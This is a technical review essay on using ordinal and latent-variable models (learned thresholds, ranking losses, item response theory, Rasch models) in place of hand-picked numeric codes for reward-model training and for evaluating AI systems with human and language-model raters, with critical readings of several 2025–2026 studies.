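The likelihood loss is minus the log of the probability of the rater's choice, so it is 1.04 if she chose "better" and 1.31 if she chose "much better". Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to reduce this loss. The software stores each gap between thresholds as an exponential, which is always positive, so the thresholds stay in order.

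The loss uses only each rating level's rank, as in any cumulative model, so it doesn't need numeric codes, whereas the soft labels that Liu and colleagues analysed do.

The levels still affect how far apart the rewards are. For a pair rated "slightly better", the loss is lowest at d = 1, the middle of the interval, so training shrinks any larger lead. The interval for "much better" has no upper limit. The method can therefore distinguish the earlier spelling mistake from the dangerous dose if raters choose different levels for the two pairs, whereas binary training treats them alike.

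Afsharrad and colleagues also tried an all-threshold loss, which treats every threshold as a separate yes-or-no question. For a pair rated "better", d should be above the five lower thresholds and below the top one. Each threshold adds a logistic loss, and at d = 2 the six losses add up to 1.10. A rating far from d gives a larger loss because more thresholds are on the wrong side of d. The printed formula gives "about the same" and "slightly better" (for the first response) the same loss, presumably because of an indexing error. If the training code has the same error, it would put this loss at a disadvantage.

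One version of the likelihood method learns three thresholds instead of six by making them symmetric, so that a boundary for "much better" at 3 has a mirror image at −3. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two responses reverses the rating. They suggest that raters might break this symmetry, for instance by criticising more strongly than they praise. But every comparison praises one response and criticises the other, and which one comes first is usually arbitrary. A preference for one position on the screen is the main thing that could break the symmetry. This preference looks tiny in HelpSteer2, since *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the paper on that dataset's successor, gives the average HelpSteer2 label as 0.065.

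### Why the thresholds need a penalty

When a pair is rated "better" and d is 2.25, the middle of that rating's interval, the model gives the rating a probability of 36%. Doubling every reward and threshold raises the probability to 64%, and doubling them again raises it to 91%. When every training pair lies in its correct interval, each doubling reduces the loss, so no finite rewards and thresholds minimize it.

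Real ratings contain disagreements, and a pair in the wrong interval costs more as the scale grows, which normally stops the growth. But a reward model with billions of parameters can come close to memorising its training labels. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained without a penalty, thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout. (Ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards can grow for the same reason.)

To fix this, they add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. This keeps the thresholds bounded, and the rewards too, because the two have to match. They tried values of λ from 0 to 10, and the best were between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset.

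So the developer chooses λ instead of a number for each level. Squaring makes the penalty heaviest for the outer thresholds, so λ could change the relative widths of the intervals as well as the overall scale. With λ at 0.1, the thresholds also jumped suddenly during training, and the team excluded the model versions saved during those jumps.

### Results on two benchmarks

The experiments used HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, each with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr), which makes six combinations. Afsharrad and colleagues tested the reward models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which concentrates on subtle differences in content and on differences in style. Averaging their published scores over the six combinations gives:

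| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Weight | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Learned thresholds, not symmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3 | 60.7 |

The symmetric likelihood method has the highest average on both benchmarks. On RewardBench, it ranks first in 3 of the 6 combinations, while weights lead in two and soft labels in one. On RM-Bench, it ranks first in 4 of 6, and margins and the all-threshold loss lead in one each. The abstract's "competitive or superior" is fair, but its "consistently" is a little too strong.

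The other two ways of learning thresholds do worse than fixed weights on both benchmarks, so learning the boundaries doesn't reliably help by itself. The gap between the two likelihood versions is also suspicious. With Zephyr and HelpSteer3, the symmetric version scores 76.4% on RewardBench and the other scores 68.5%, even though the second version can represent every solution that the first can. Its three extra parameters, in a 7-billion-parameter model, are unlikely to cause that much overfitting. Unstable training is a better explanation, and if training is that unstable, much smaller gaps between methods could also be due to chance.

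Every score comes from a single random seed, so the tables can't show how much the scores vary by chance. But the paper reports two RM-Bench results for the symmetric method with Llama and HelpSteer2, and they differ on the hard pairs (48.7% and 41.8%), perhaps because the training lengths differed. A lead of one to three points over the better baselines doesn't mean much against variation of that size.

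### Predicting how strong a preference is

Thresholds also let a reward model predict the level that raters chose, which neither benchmark tests. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this ability on 448 HelpSteer2 pairs. For comparison, they froze reward models already trained with margins, weights or soft labels, then fitted thresholds.

| Method | Exact level | Within one level | Average error in levels |
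|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.667 |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.181 |
| Soft label, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.725 |
| Symmetric thresholds, trained jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.060 |

Joint training does far better than the three baselines, but the baselines are very poor. Choosing one of the seven levels at random would be exactly right 14.3% of the time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives the standard deviation of the HelpSteer2 labels as 1.719, so answering "about the same" for every pair would be off by at most 1.72 levels on average across the dataset. All three baselines have average errors at least that large.

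One likely cause is that the team fitted thresholds to the frozen rewards without also fitting a common factor to rescale them. The ordered model assumes noise of a fixed size, so a reward model with very spread-out scores will look much more certain than it is. A fairer comparison would fit that factor too. The test is good evidence that joint training learns something about the strength of preferences, but weak evidence that fitting thresholds afterwards can't do the same.

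The main text reports much higher accuracy "on validation data", about 55% exact and 85% within one level, but an appendix explains that this result is for HelpSteer3. HelpSteer2's labels have one peak near 0, while about 80% of HelpSteer3 belongs to subsets whose labels have two peaks, near −2 and 2. On those subsets, a model that gets the direction right can often get the level right by predicting −2 or 2. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but quoting either without naming its dataset would be misleading. On HelpSteer2's training pairs, exact accuracy was 60.2%, twice the figure on the test pairs, so much of what the model learned about levels didn't generalize to new pairs.

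### Shifted labels and smaller errors

Two of the paper's other claims sound more relevant to the choice of codes than they are. The first concerns what the paper calls systematic shift noise. Afsharrad and colleagues moved some of the training labels one level up or down, with equal probability, and retrained the symmetric model:

| Share of labels affected | RewardBench, shifted by one level | RewardBench, replaced at random |
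|---|---|---|
| none | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

They conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic bias, but moving labels up or down by coin flip isn't a systematic bias. A move of one level also can't reverse a preference, since "slightly better" becomes either "about the same" or "better". RewardBench checks only the direction of the preference, so we'd expect the score to hold up. It might have held up just as well with margins or weights, which the team didn't test this way. When labels are replaced at random, they can point in the wrong direction, and the scores fall steadily.

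The shift also doesn't test invariance to codes, because it moves pairs to different levels and so changes the data. Renaming the levels would not move any pair.

The second claim is that the average error became 87% smaller. An error is a benchmark pair in which the worse response gets the higher reward, and its size is the difference between the two rewards. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training produced 433 errors averaging 3.827, while the symmetric method produced 282 averaging 0.501.

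These errors are in raw reward units, and the appendices describe no step to put the two models on the same scale. The penalty on the thresholds keeps one model's rewards small, but nothing comparable limits the Bradley-Terry model's. Dividing every Bradley-Terry reward by 7.6 would reduce that model's average error to 0.50 without changing any rankings. Each model's largest error, about 20 for Bradley-Terry and 2.5 for the other, is roughly five times its average, as we'd expect if scale were the main difference. A developer can correct for overall scale during later training.

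The drop from 433 errors to 282, which doesn't depend on units, is the more interesting result. It suggests that the levels contain useful information that binary training discards, but margins and weights also use the levels, so thresholds may not be the best way to use that information.

### One set of thresholds for all raters

The method uses the same thresholds for every rater, so it can't correct for a rater who systematically says "much better" when others would say "better". Unlike general harshness, which does little damage in a comparison because it lowers both responses' scores, this bias doesn't cancel out of the difference. The graded response model would give such a rater her own thresholds, but only if the dataset records which rater gave each rating.

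HelpSteer2's pooled labels depend on the numeric codes. NVIDIA's team pooled the ratings by averaging their codes, so a different code for "much better" can change a pair's recorded level. The threshold model would then receive a different label for the same opinions. The model is invariant only to recoding done after pooling. To make it invariant to the coding of individual ratings too, a developer would have to train on each rating separately.

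Afsharrad and colleagues didn't train a language model on any of these rewards. They sketch a version for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model, but leave testing it to future work. No one else appears to have published a replication of their results. Researchers have trained models on rewards from two other methods that avoid hand-picked codes.

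### Learning only from the order of ratings

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) trains a reward model on ratings of single behaviours, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good" for a recording of a simulated robot. Each training step draws one recording from every category, adds up the model's predicted rewards over each recording (counting later ones slightly less), and ranks the totals. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted ranks and the categories' places in the order. If three recordings come from categories 1, 2 and 0 and their predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. A smooth approximation of the ranking function allows training by gradient descent.

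This method doesn't need codes or thresholds. Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimizes the loss if and only if it scores every recording above all recordings in lower categories. The proof assumes noise-free ratings, so it doesn't cover cases where one person rates an output "very poor" and another rates it "excellent".

The result also shows that the ratings don't determine the spacing between rewards. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for a bad, a neutral and a good recording satisfy the loss perfectly, and so do rewards of 1, 2 and 5, though we saw that these two sets can produce very different language models. Which set the network learns depends on its starting values and whatever else shapes its training.

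The approach worked well for robots. With simulated ratings collected in advance, agents trained on these rewards learned faster or reached higher final scores on all three tasks than agents trained with an older rating-based method that needs fixed category boundaries. When ratings were collected during training, the new method reached higher final scores than all four competing methods on four of six tasks. Some of that advantage could come from a different schedule for collecting ratings, although in a check on three tasks, the schedule and the choice of recordings made only a small difference.

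In a study with two tasks, eight people also gave 100 ratings per task, using as many categories as they liked. They used between 4 and 12 categories and often rated recordings with similar true scores differently. The new method still did better on both tasks. This is stronger evidence than a ranking benchmark because the study measures how well the trained agent performs. But each reward model learned from one person's ratings, so the study doesn't test what happens when raters disagree. It also didn't involve language models.

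### Learned weights for checklists

Developers increasingly score language models' answers with rubrics, which are checklists of criteria written for a particular request. Another language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the sum of the points for the criteria met. With only two categories per criterion, the spacing between categories doesn't matter, but someone still has to decide how many points each criterion is worth.

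*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a latent score θ. The method, Rubric Response Theory, gives each criterion j a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, and models the probability of meeting it as F(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)). A small network predicts both parameters from the text of the request and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the most probable θ given all the verdicts and a normal prior.

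If F is logistic, this is a weighted checklist in disguise. Let Gⱼ be 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and let s² be the variance of the prior. Setting the slope of the log-posterior to zero gives

Σ aⱼGⱼ = Σ aⱼσ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)) + θ/s².

The verdicts appear only on the left side of the equation. The right side increases with θ and is the same function for every answer to the request, so ranking answers by θ is the same as ranking them by Σ aⱼGⱼ. The discriminations aⱼ replace the points as weights. Difficulty can change the distances between rewards but not their order.

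Yazdani and colleagues chose the normal curve for F because it lets difficulty affect the order. Suppose a checklist has an easy criterion (b = 0) and a hard one (b = 2), both with a discrimination of 1, and the prior has a variance of 1:

| The answer meets | θ with a logistic curve | θ with a normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| only the easy criterion | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| only the hard criterion | 0.28 | 0.62 |

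The two curves have similar shapes, and few developers would have a view on which is right, but one gives these answers equal scores and the other scores the second higher. Meeting an additional criterion always raises an answer's score under either curve, so the choice of curve can affect the ranking of two answers only when each meets a criterion that the other misses.

A larger change is in what the weights mean. Developers assign points according to how much each criterion should count, but a criterion's discrimination measures how much its verdict reveals about a quality that all the criteria are supposed to share, as Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge. If a developer gives ten points to "does not recommend a dangerous dose", and meeting that criterion has little to do with meeting the others, the model will tend to give it a low weight. For rubrics with explicit trade-offs, Yazdani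 and colleagues suggest using several latent qualities, but the developer then has to choose how much each quality counts.

The learned discriminations also add little to prediction. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. The model gave a met criterion a higher probability than an unmet one 79.5% of the time with learned discriminations and 79.4% with all of them fixed at 1.

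They did train language models on the rewards, using a method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same request. With Qwen3.5-4B, the model trained on latent scores met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria, averaged over four datasets, than the one trained on summed points. It scored higher even on summed points. Part of the reason may be that latent scores produce fewer ties, since this method can't learn to prefer one tied answer over another. With two other models, the differences in criteria met were −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. Each condition had one training run, and GPT-5.5 gave all the verdicts, so these results provide little evidence about ratings from people.

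## Do latent scores improve evaluations of AI systems?

Latent scores can be used to compare AI systems as well as to train them. They improve an evaluation if they rank outputs or systems better than coded means do. They might do this by correcting for severe raters, giving more weight to reliable raters, or avoiding hand-picked codes. Most published comparisons change several of these at once, so a better ranking from latent scores doesn't show that hand-picked codes made the other ranking worse.

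### OpenAI's summaries, scored again

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, which the paper calls policies: 17 variants of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences.

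The raters agreed only moderately. Their quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to the large share of 7s, because kappa discounts agreement on a score that nearly everyone gives. Two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time.

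They then ranked the policies in three ways. T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, had the highest mean rating of the AI systems, followed by a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries and one of the same size trained with human feedback. A partial credit model, which has no term for the rater, moved the human-feedback model to second place. The many-facet Rasch model, which adjusts for rater severity, ranked two human-feedback models above both T5 and the human writers.

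Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw means misrepresent how good the systems are. But their study has no independent measure of quality, so the changed ranking doesn't show which ranking is right. They call the analysis a proof of concept.

They attribute the change to some policies having lenient raters and others having harsh ones. The design makes this unlikely, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they rated. If the same people rate equal numbers of outputs from systems A and B, a rater who scores everything one point lower reduces both means equally, so the order stays the same. Correcting for severity should therefore have changed the ranking of the policies very little.

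### Why raters need outputs in common

Correcting for rater severity matters more when different people rate different systems, but it then requires some overlap between the groups of raters. Suppose ten people rated only system A's outputs and ten others rated only system B's. In a Rasch-family model, a rating depends on the output's quality, θ, minus the rater's severity. Adding 1 to the θ of every output from B and 1 to the severity of everyone who rated B changes no probabilities. The ratings therefore fit "B is excellent and had harsh raters" as well as "B is poor and had lenient raters", and more ratings collected this way wouldn't help.

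If both groups also rate the same 20 outputs, any consistent difference in those ratings must come from the raters. If B's group turns out to be 0.5 more severe on the latent scale, the model raises B's outputs by 0.5 relative to A's. Ann and Carl can be compared even if they have no outputs in common, as long as both share outputs with Beth. But if Ann and Beth share only two outputs, an error in that comparison carries over to everything Carl rated.

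Another solution is to assign outputs to raters at random. Each rater's batch then has about the same average quality, so a low average rating is evidence that the rater is severe.

Niu, Bradley and colleagues warn in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that severity adjustments can mislead when raters are poorly connected or the model fits badly. Their abstract describes an example with human safety ratings from the DICES dataset, in which the Rasch analysis revealed differences in severity and problems with the rating scale. The introduction describes a different example, in which three senior scientists rated 40 junior ones and some of the data were simulated. In either case, they claim a better diagnosis of the raters and the scale, which is useful but doesn't show that the adjusted scores rank AI systems more accurately.

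In the OpenAI data, only 371 summaries had ratings from two or more people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also count raters as linked if they scored different summaries of the same article. But their model has no term for the article, so these links can't be used to estimate rater severity unless we assume that the summaries of an article are equally good on average.

### Nineteen separate scales

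There are even fewer links between raters than the total of 371 suggests, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each policy. Each model had only about 20 summaries with more than one rater, and connecting all 15 raters through pairs takes at least 14 such summaries.

Fitting each policy separately also lets differences in rater severity distort the comparison between policies, which is the problem that overlap is meant to solve. Within T5's fit, adding 1 to every θ and every severity changes no probability, so the software has to pick a solution by convention, such as setting the average severity to zero. If it does this separately for each policy, a policy with unusually harsh raters gets no correction for their harshness, because their average severity is set to zero like that of every other policy's raters. The paper describes no step that puts the 19 fits on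 a common scale, yet it compares the policies by their average θ.

Fitting each policy separately can also cancel part of a rater's real opinion of a policy. Suppose one rater scores 80 of a policy's summaries and another scores 20. They are equally severe on every other policy, but the first dislikes this one and places its summaries 1 unit lower than the second does. If the model gives both raters the same severity, the policy's average is 0.8 below the second rater's view of it. A separate fit makes the first rater 0.5 more severe than average and the second 0.5 more lenient, so the policy's average is only 0.5 below. The policy gains 0.3 because the separate fit counts the first rater's low opinion of it as general severity. This effect may have helped the larger human-feedback model, since the paper describes its raters as severe.

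Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint model with a term for each policy but couldn't estimate it. This is probably because each summary belongs to only one policy, so raising a policy's term and lowering the θ of all its summaries by the same amount leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. A joint model could omit that term and give every summary its own θ and every rater one severity. The analyst could then average θ over each policy's summaries. That would be a much better test of whether rater severity distorted the original ranking.

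Comparing the partial credit model with the raw mean doesn't isolate the effect of the numeric codes, even though neither corrects for severity. The partial credit model too was fitted separately to each policy. It also needs one category per summary and criterion, so Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish averaged the codes of different raters and rounded the result. For example, ratings of 4, 4 and 7 became a 5, but would have become a 6 if the top category had been coded 9 instead of 7. The model's input therefore depends on the numeric codes, though only for summaries with several raters.

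### Raters who prefer the middle

The many-facet model in this study also had separate thresholds for each rater, to allow for people who avoid the ends of the scale. The paper describes these raters inconsistently, first saying that their thresholds are close together and then that a large standard deviation of the thresholds indicates a preference for the middle of the scale.

In the Rasch equation, each threshold marks the point where two neighbouring categories are equally likely. A rater who prefers the middle categories moves up from the bottom ones easily, so her lower thresholds are low. She rarely moves into the top categories, so her upper thresholds are high, and her thresholds are therefore far apart. The table gives three invented raters' probabilities of choosing each of five categories when quality minus difficulty minus severity is zero.

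| Thresholds | Standard deviation | Very poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 2.24 | 1% | 21% | 56% | 21% | 1% |
| −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.56 | 11% | 24% | 30% | 24% | 11% |
| 3, 1, −1, −3 | 2.24 | 47% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 47% |

The paper's second description is right as long as the thresholds are in order. The last rater has the same standard deviation as the first but gives almost only the two extreme ratings, because her thresholds are in reverse order. Using the standard deviation to find raters who prefer the middle therefore requires checking the order too. The paper takes Rater 10's very large standard deviations for many policies as a preference for the middle.

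### Simulated leaderboards

Simulated ratings can provide an independent standard because the true order of the systems is known. Katoch and colleagues simulated 30 AI systems under six ways of scheduling comparisons, with three mixtures of ratings and pairwise choices. Their model combines a many-facet Rasch model for the ratings with a Bradley-Terry model that corrects for biases such as favoring the answer in a particular position.

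Over 50 trials per setting, the combined model recovered the true order better than win rates or average scores in almost all settings. Its advantage was largest when the schedule gave systems different kinds of opponents and judges. This supports correcting for judges' severity in unbalanced designs, at least when real judges have the kinds of bias that the model assumes. But the combined model also uses both kinds of data, so the simulation can't show how much of its advantage came from treating the ratings as ordinal.

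On real data from MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 judges chat models, the corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80. If there were no ties, they disagreed about the order of one pair of systems in ten. There is again no independent standard to check the rankings against. The direction of the corrections is also puzzling. The model estimates that GPT-4 favours systems from its own family, so the correction should lower their scores, but according to the caption to the results, "provider-affiliated" systems received the largest upward corrections.

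### Combining language-model judges

The best evidence that latent scores can improve on means comes from Ahn, whose AGORA method fits a graded response model to the ratings of several language-model judges. Ahn compared the results with human ratings on three benchmarks:

- SummEval has 1,600 news summaries, which three experts rated on four criteria.
- Topical-Chat has 360 replies in conversations, which three people rated on six criteria.
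- WMT22 has 19,725 English-to-German translations with quality scores from professionals.

The main experiment used five judges of uneven strength, chosen before any fitting. Ahn also drew 30 random groups of five from a pool of 14 judges and tested them on samples of 50 outputs. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

| Benchmark | Main five judges, mean | Main five judges, AGORA | Random groups, mean | Random groups, AGORA |
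|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.521 | 0.556 | 0.510 | 0.518 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.672 | 0.705 | 0.715 | 0.718 |
| WMT22 | 0.416 | 0.426 | 0.442 | 0.442 |

AGORA improved on the mean in the main experiment, but hardly at all with random groups of judges. With all 14 judges on SummEval, the gain in correlation was 0.005. These correlations measure how well the method orders individual outputs, and Ahn didn't test whether it orders AI systems better than the mean does.

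Ahn doesn't explain how several people's ratings were combined into one human reference per output. If Ahn averaged numeric codes, as researchers usually do, the reference also depends on the choice of codes, and changing the code for the bottom category could change which of two summaries ranks higher. A method could then come closer to what readers value and still score worse against the reference.

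### Where AGORA's gain comes from

Severity can't explain the gain. Every judge rated every output, so a judge who always gives one point less lowers all the means equally.

Reliability weighting explains most of it. Ahn separated the effects by keeping the fitted thresholds but giving all judges the same discrimination when computing the scores:

| Method | SummEval, all outputs | Topical-Chat, all outputs | SummEval, samples of 50 | Topical-Chat, samples of 50 |
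|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded mean | 0.521 | 0.672 | 0.526 | 0.668 |
| Latent score, equal discriminations | 0.533 | 0.672 | 0.540 | 0.684 |
| Latent score, fitted discriminations | 0.556 | 0.705 | 0.550 | 0.696 |

On the full benchmarks, switching to latent scores with equal discriminations adds 0.012 on SummEval and nothing on Topical-Chat. Weighting judges by their fitted discriminations then adds 0.023 on SummEval and 0.033 on Topical-Chat. In the samples of 50, the switch to latent scores matters slightly more than the weights.

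Reliability weighting doesn't require a latent score. Ahn also tried a coded mean that gives more weight to judges who agree with the others. It reached 0.550 on SummEval, which is 0.029 of the 0.035 gain there, and 0.686 on Topical-Chat, which is 0.014 of the 0.033 gain. So an analyst can keep the codes 1 to 5 and still get much of the benefit.

AGORA was also less affected than the mean by judges who rate at random. As Ahn added up to eight of them, the mean's correlation on SummEval fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. This is an advantage when some judges are useless, but changing the numeric codes could not have made their random ratings useful.

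The weights depend on how much the judges agree with one another, and judges can agree but still be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that on all seven of its ordinal datasets, model judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. This could be due to noise in the labels or to errors the judges share. If the judges share errors, a model like AGORA would give more weight to those who make them. On Ahn's benchmarks, however, the weights correlated with accuracy at between 0.65 and 0.82 across the 14 judges.

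The remaining step, from the coded mean to latent scores with equal discriminations, doesn't isolate the effect of the codes either, because each judge keeps her own thresholds and the model therefore also adjusts for judges who use the scale differently. Latent scores also have fewer ties. Five judges who choose from 1 to 5 can produce only 21 different means but many more patterns of ratings, and latent scores can distinguish most of them. On WMT22, AGORA ordered 64.7% of pairs correctly and the mean ordered 61.9%. On Kendall's tau-b, which adjusts for ties, AGORA scored 0.3419 and the mean scored 0.3418. This suggests that much of the difference on WMT22 came from breaking ties.

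### Audits of model judges

Two other studies from 2026 apply Rasch models to language-model judges on a large scale. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 of those models also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model scored each essay three times.

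On the Brazilian exam's scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Taking the same number of points off every essay does not change a judge's correlation.

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts a leaderboard that ranks judges by their agreement with human scores. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half the essays and subtracted it from that judge's scores on the other half. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on weighted kappa, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could detect only large reversals, so smaller ones may be real.

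This leaderboard ranks judges, not the systems they judge. Correcting for severity matters little when comparing the essays, because every judge scored every essay and a judge's constant severity affects them all equally. This complete design also made the Rasch model nearly unnecessary for measuring severity. Two implementations of the model ranked the judges in the same order as their raw means did.

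Severity matters much more when a score has to meet a fixed standard. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge would have failed 56% of all essays despite human scores high enough to pass. Subtracting the judge's average severity, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, cut this to 10%. But wrongly passed essays rose from 1% to 16% of the total, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. This correction needs human scores on the same scale as the pass mark, and it used ordinary points instead of latent scores.

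A single severity score per judge may not be enough either. On two of the four sets of English essays, all 11 judges were harsher on better essays, and the pattern held up in a check for statistical artefacts. Sachdeva and Boudol similarly found judges whose severity depended on which group a comment was about.

Estimates of severity can depend on how researchers code the human ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports one offset that was 0.46 categories below the human labels when the researchers rounded average human ratings with halves going up. The offset was 0.23 below when they used the unrounded averages, and almost exactly zero when they rounded the averages down. The apparent harshness came partly from how the researchers combined several human ratings into one.

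*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) also used SummEval, with ratings from eight people and 17 small language models. It fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings. The two sets of quality scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.371 across the 1,600 summaries. Fitting the Rasch models separately is not a problem here, because a correlation doesn't require the two scales to share a zero point or unit.

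The correlation of 0.371 is weak evidence about whether latent scores are better than means. If every rater in a group scored every summary on all four criteria, a summary's θ depends only on its total score, as in any Rasch-family model. Ranking the summaries by their coded means would then give the same correlation.

The choice of human raters had a much larger effect. For the seven language models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.408 with all eight people to 0.688 when Cong and colleagues kept only the three experts. This increase of 0.28 is eight times AGORA's 0.035 gain over the mean on SummEval with its main five judges, although the two studies used different judges and combined the criteria differently. Someone with a limited budget may improve an evaluation more by hiring better raters than by fitting a better model to the ratings.

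Cong and colleagues mainly wanted to know which ratings are difficult to make. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the distances between the actual ratings and those the model expected. These distances barely correlated between people and language models (0.089). Language models' ratings were especially unpredictable for factual consistency, and people's ratings were for coherence. The measure could help decide which ratings a person should check. But it uses differences between actual and expected numeric codes, so it treats being off by one category as equally serious anywhere on the scale.

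### Testing the codes alone

None of these studies isolates the benefit of avoiding numeric codes. Ahn's latent scores with equal discriminations come closest, but they also break ties and adjust for how each judge uses the scale. When outputs all have the same raters, a Rasch-family model ranks them exactly as codes of 1 to 5 do, so their order can't show this benefit.

A cleaner experiment would have the same people rate every output. The researchers would fit a cumulative model with the same thresholds and discrimination for every rater, then compare its ranking with the rankings from coded means under several plausible sets of codes, treating ties the same way for both methods. This would rule out rater severity and reliability weighting as explanations for any difference between the rankings.

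Testing whether latent scores improve evaluations would require a standard of quality that isn't an average of coded ratings. For summaries, the standard could be the time an editor needs to correct each one, or how often other people choose it over an alternative. The best numeric codes could differ between these standards because they measure different things.

Where no such standard exists, researchers can at least judge an evaluation method by whether it produces the same ranking of systems when repeated, as *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) proposes. A latent score that gave more stable rankings than a coded mean would be useful. But stability doesn't show that a ranking is right, since ranking summaries by length would give the same result every time.

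Researchers could also publish both coded means and an ordinal analysis of the same ratings. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) comes close to this, ranking summarisation systems by their average ratings but using an ordinal regression to decide which differences are significant. Adding the ranking from the ordinal model would take almost no extra work and would show readers whether the two methods rank the systems differently.

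The experiment also needs close pairs of systems like A and B from the running example, where one fails more often and the other excels more often. A and C would be a poor test because A overtakes C only under extreme codes, so most methods would rank them the same way.
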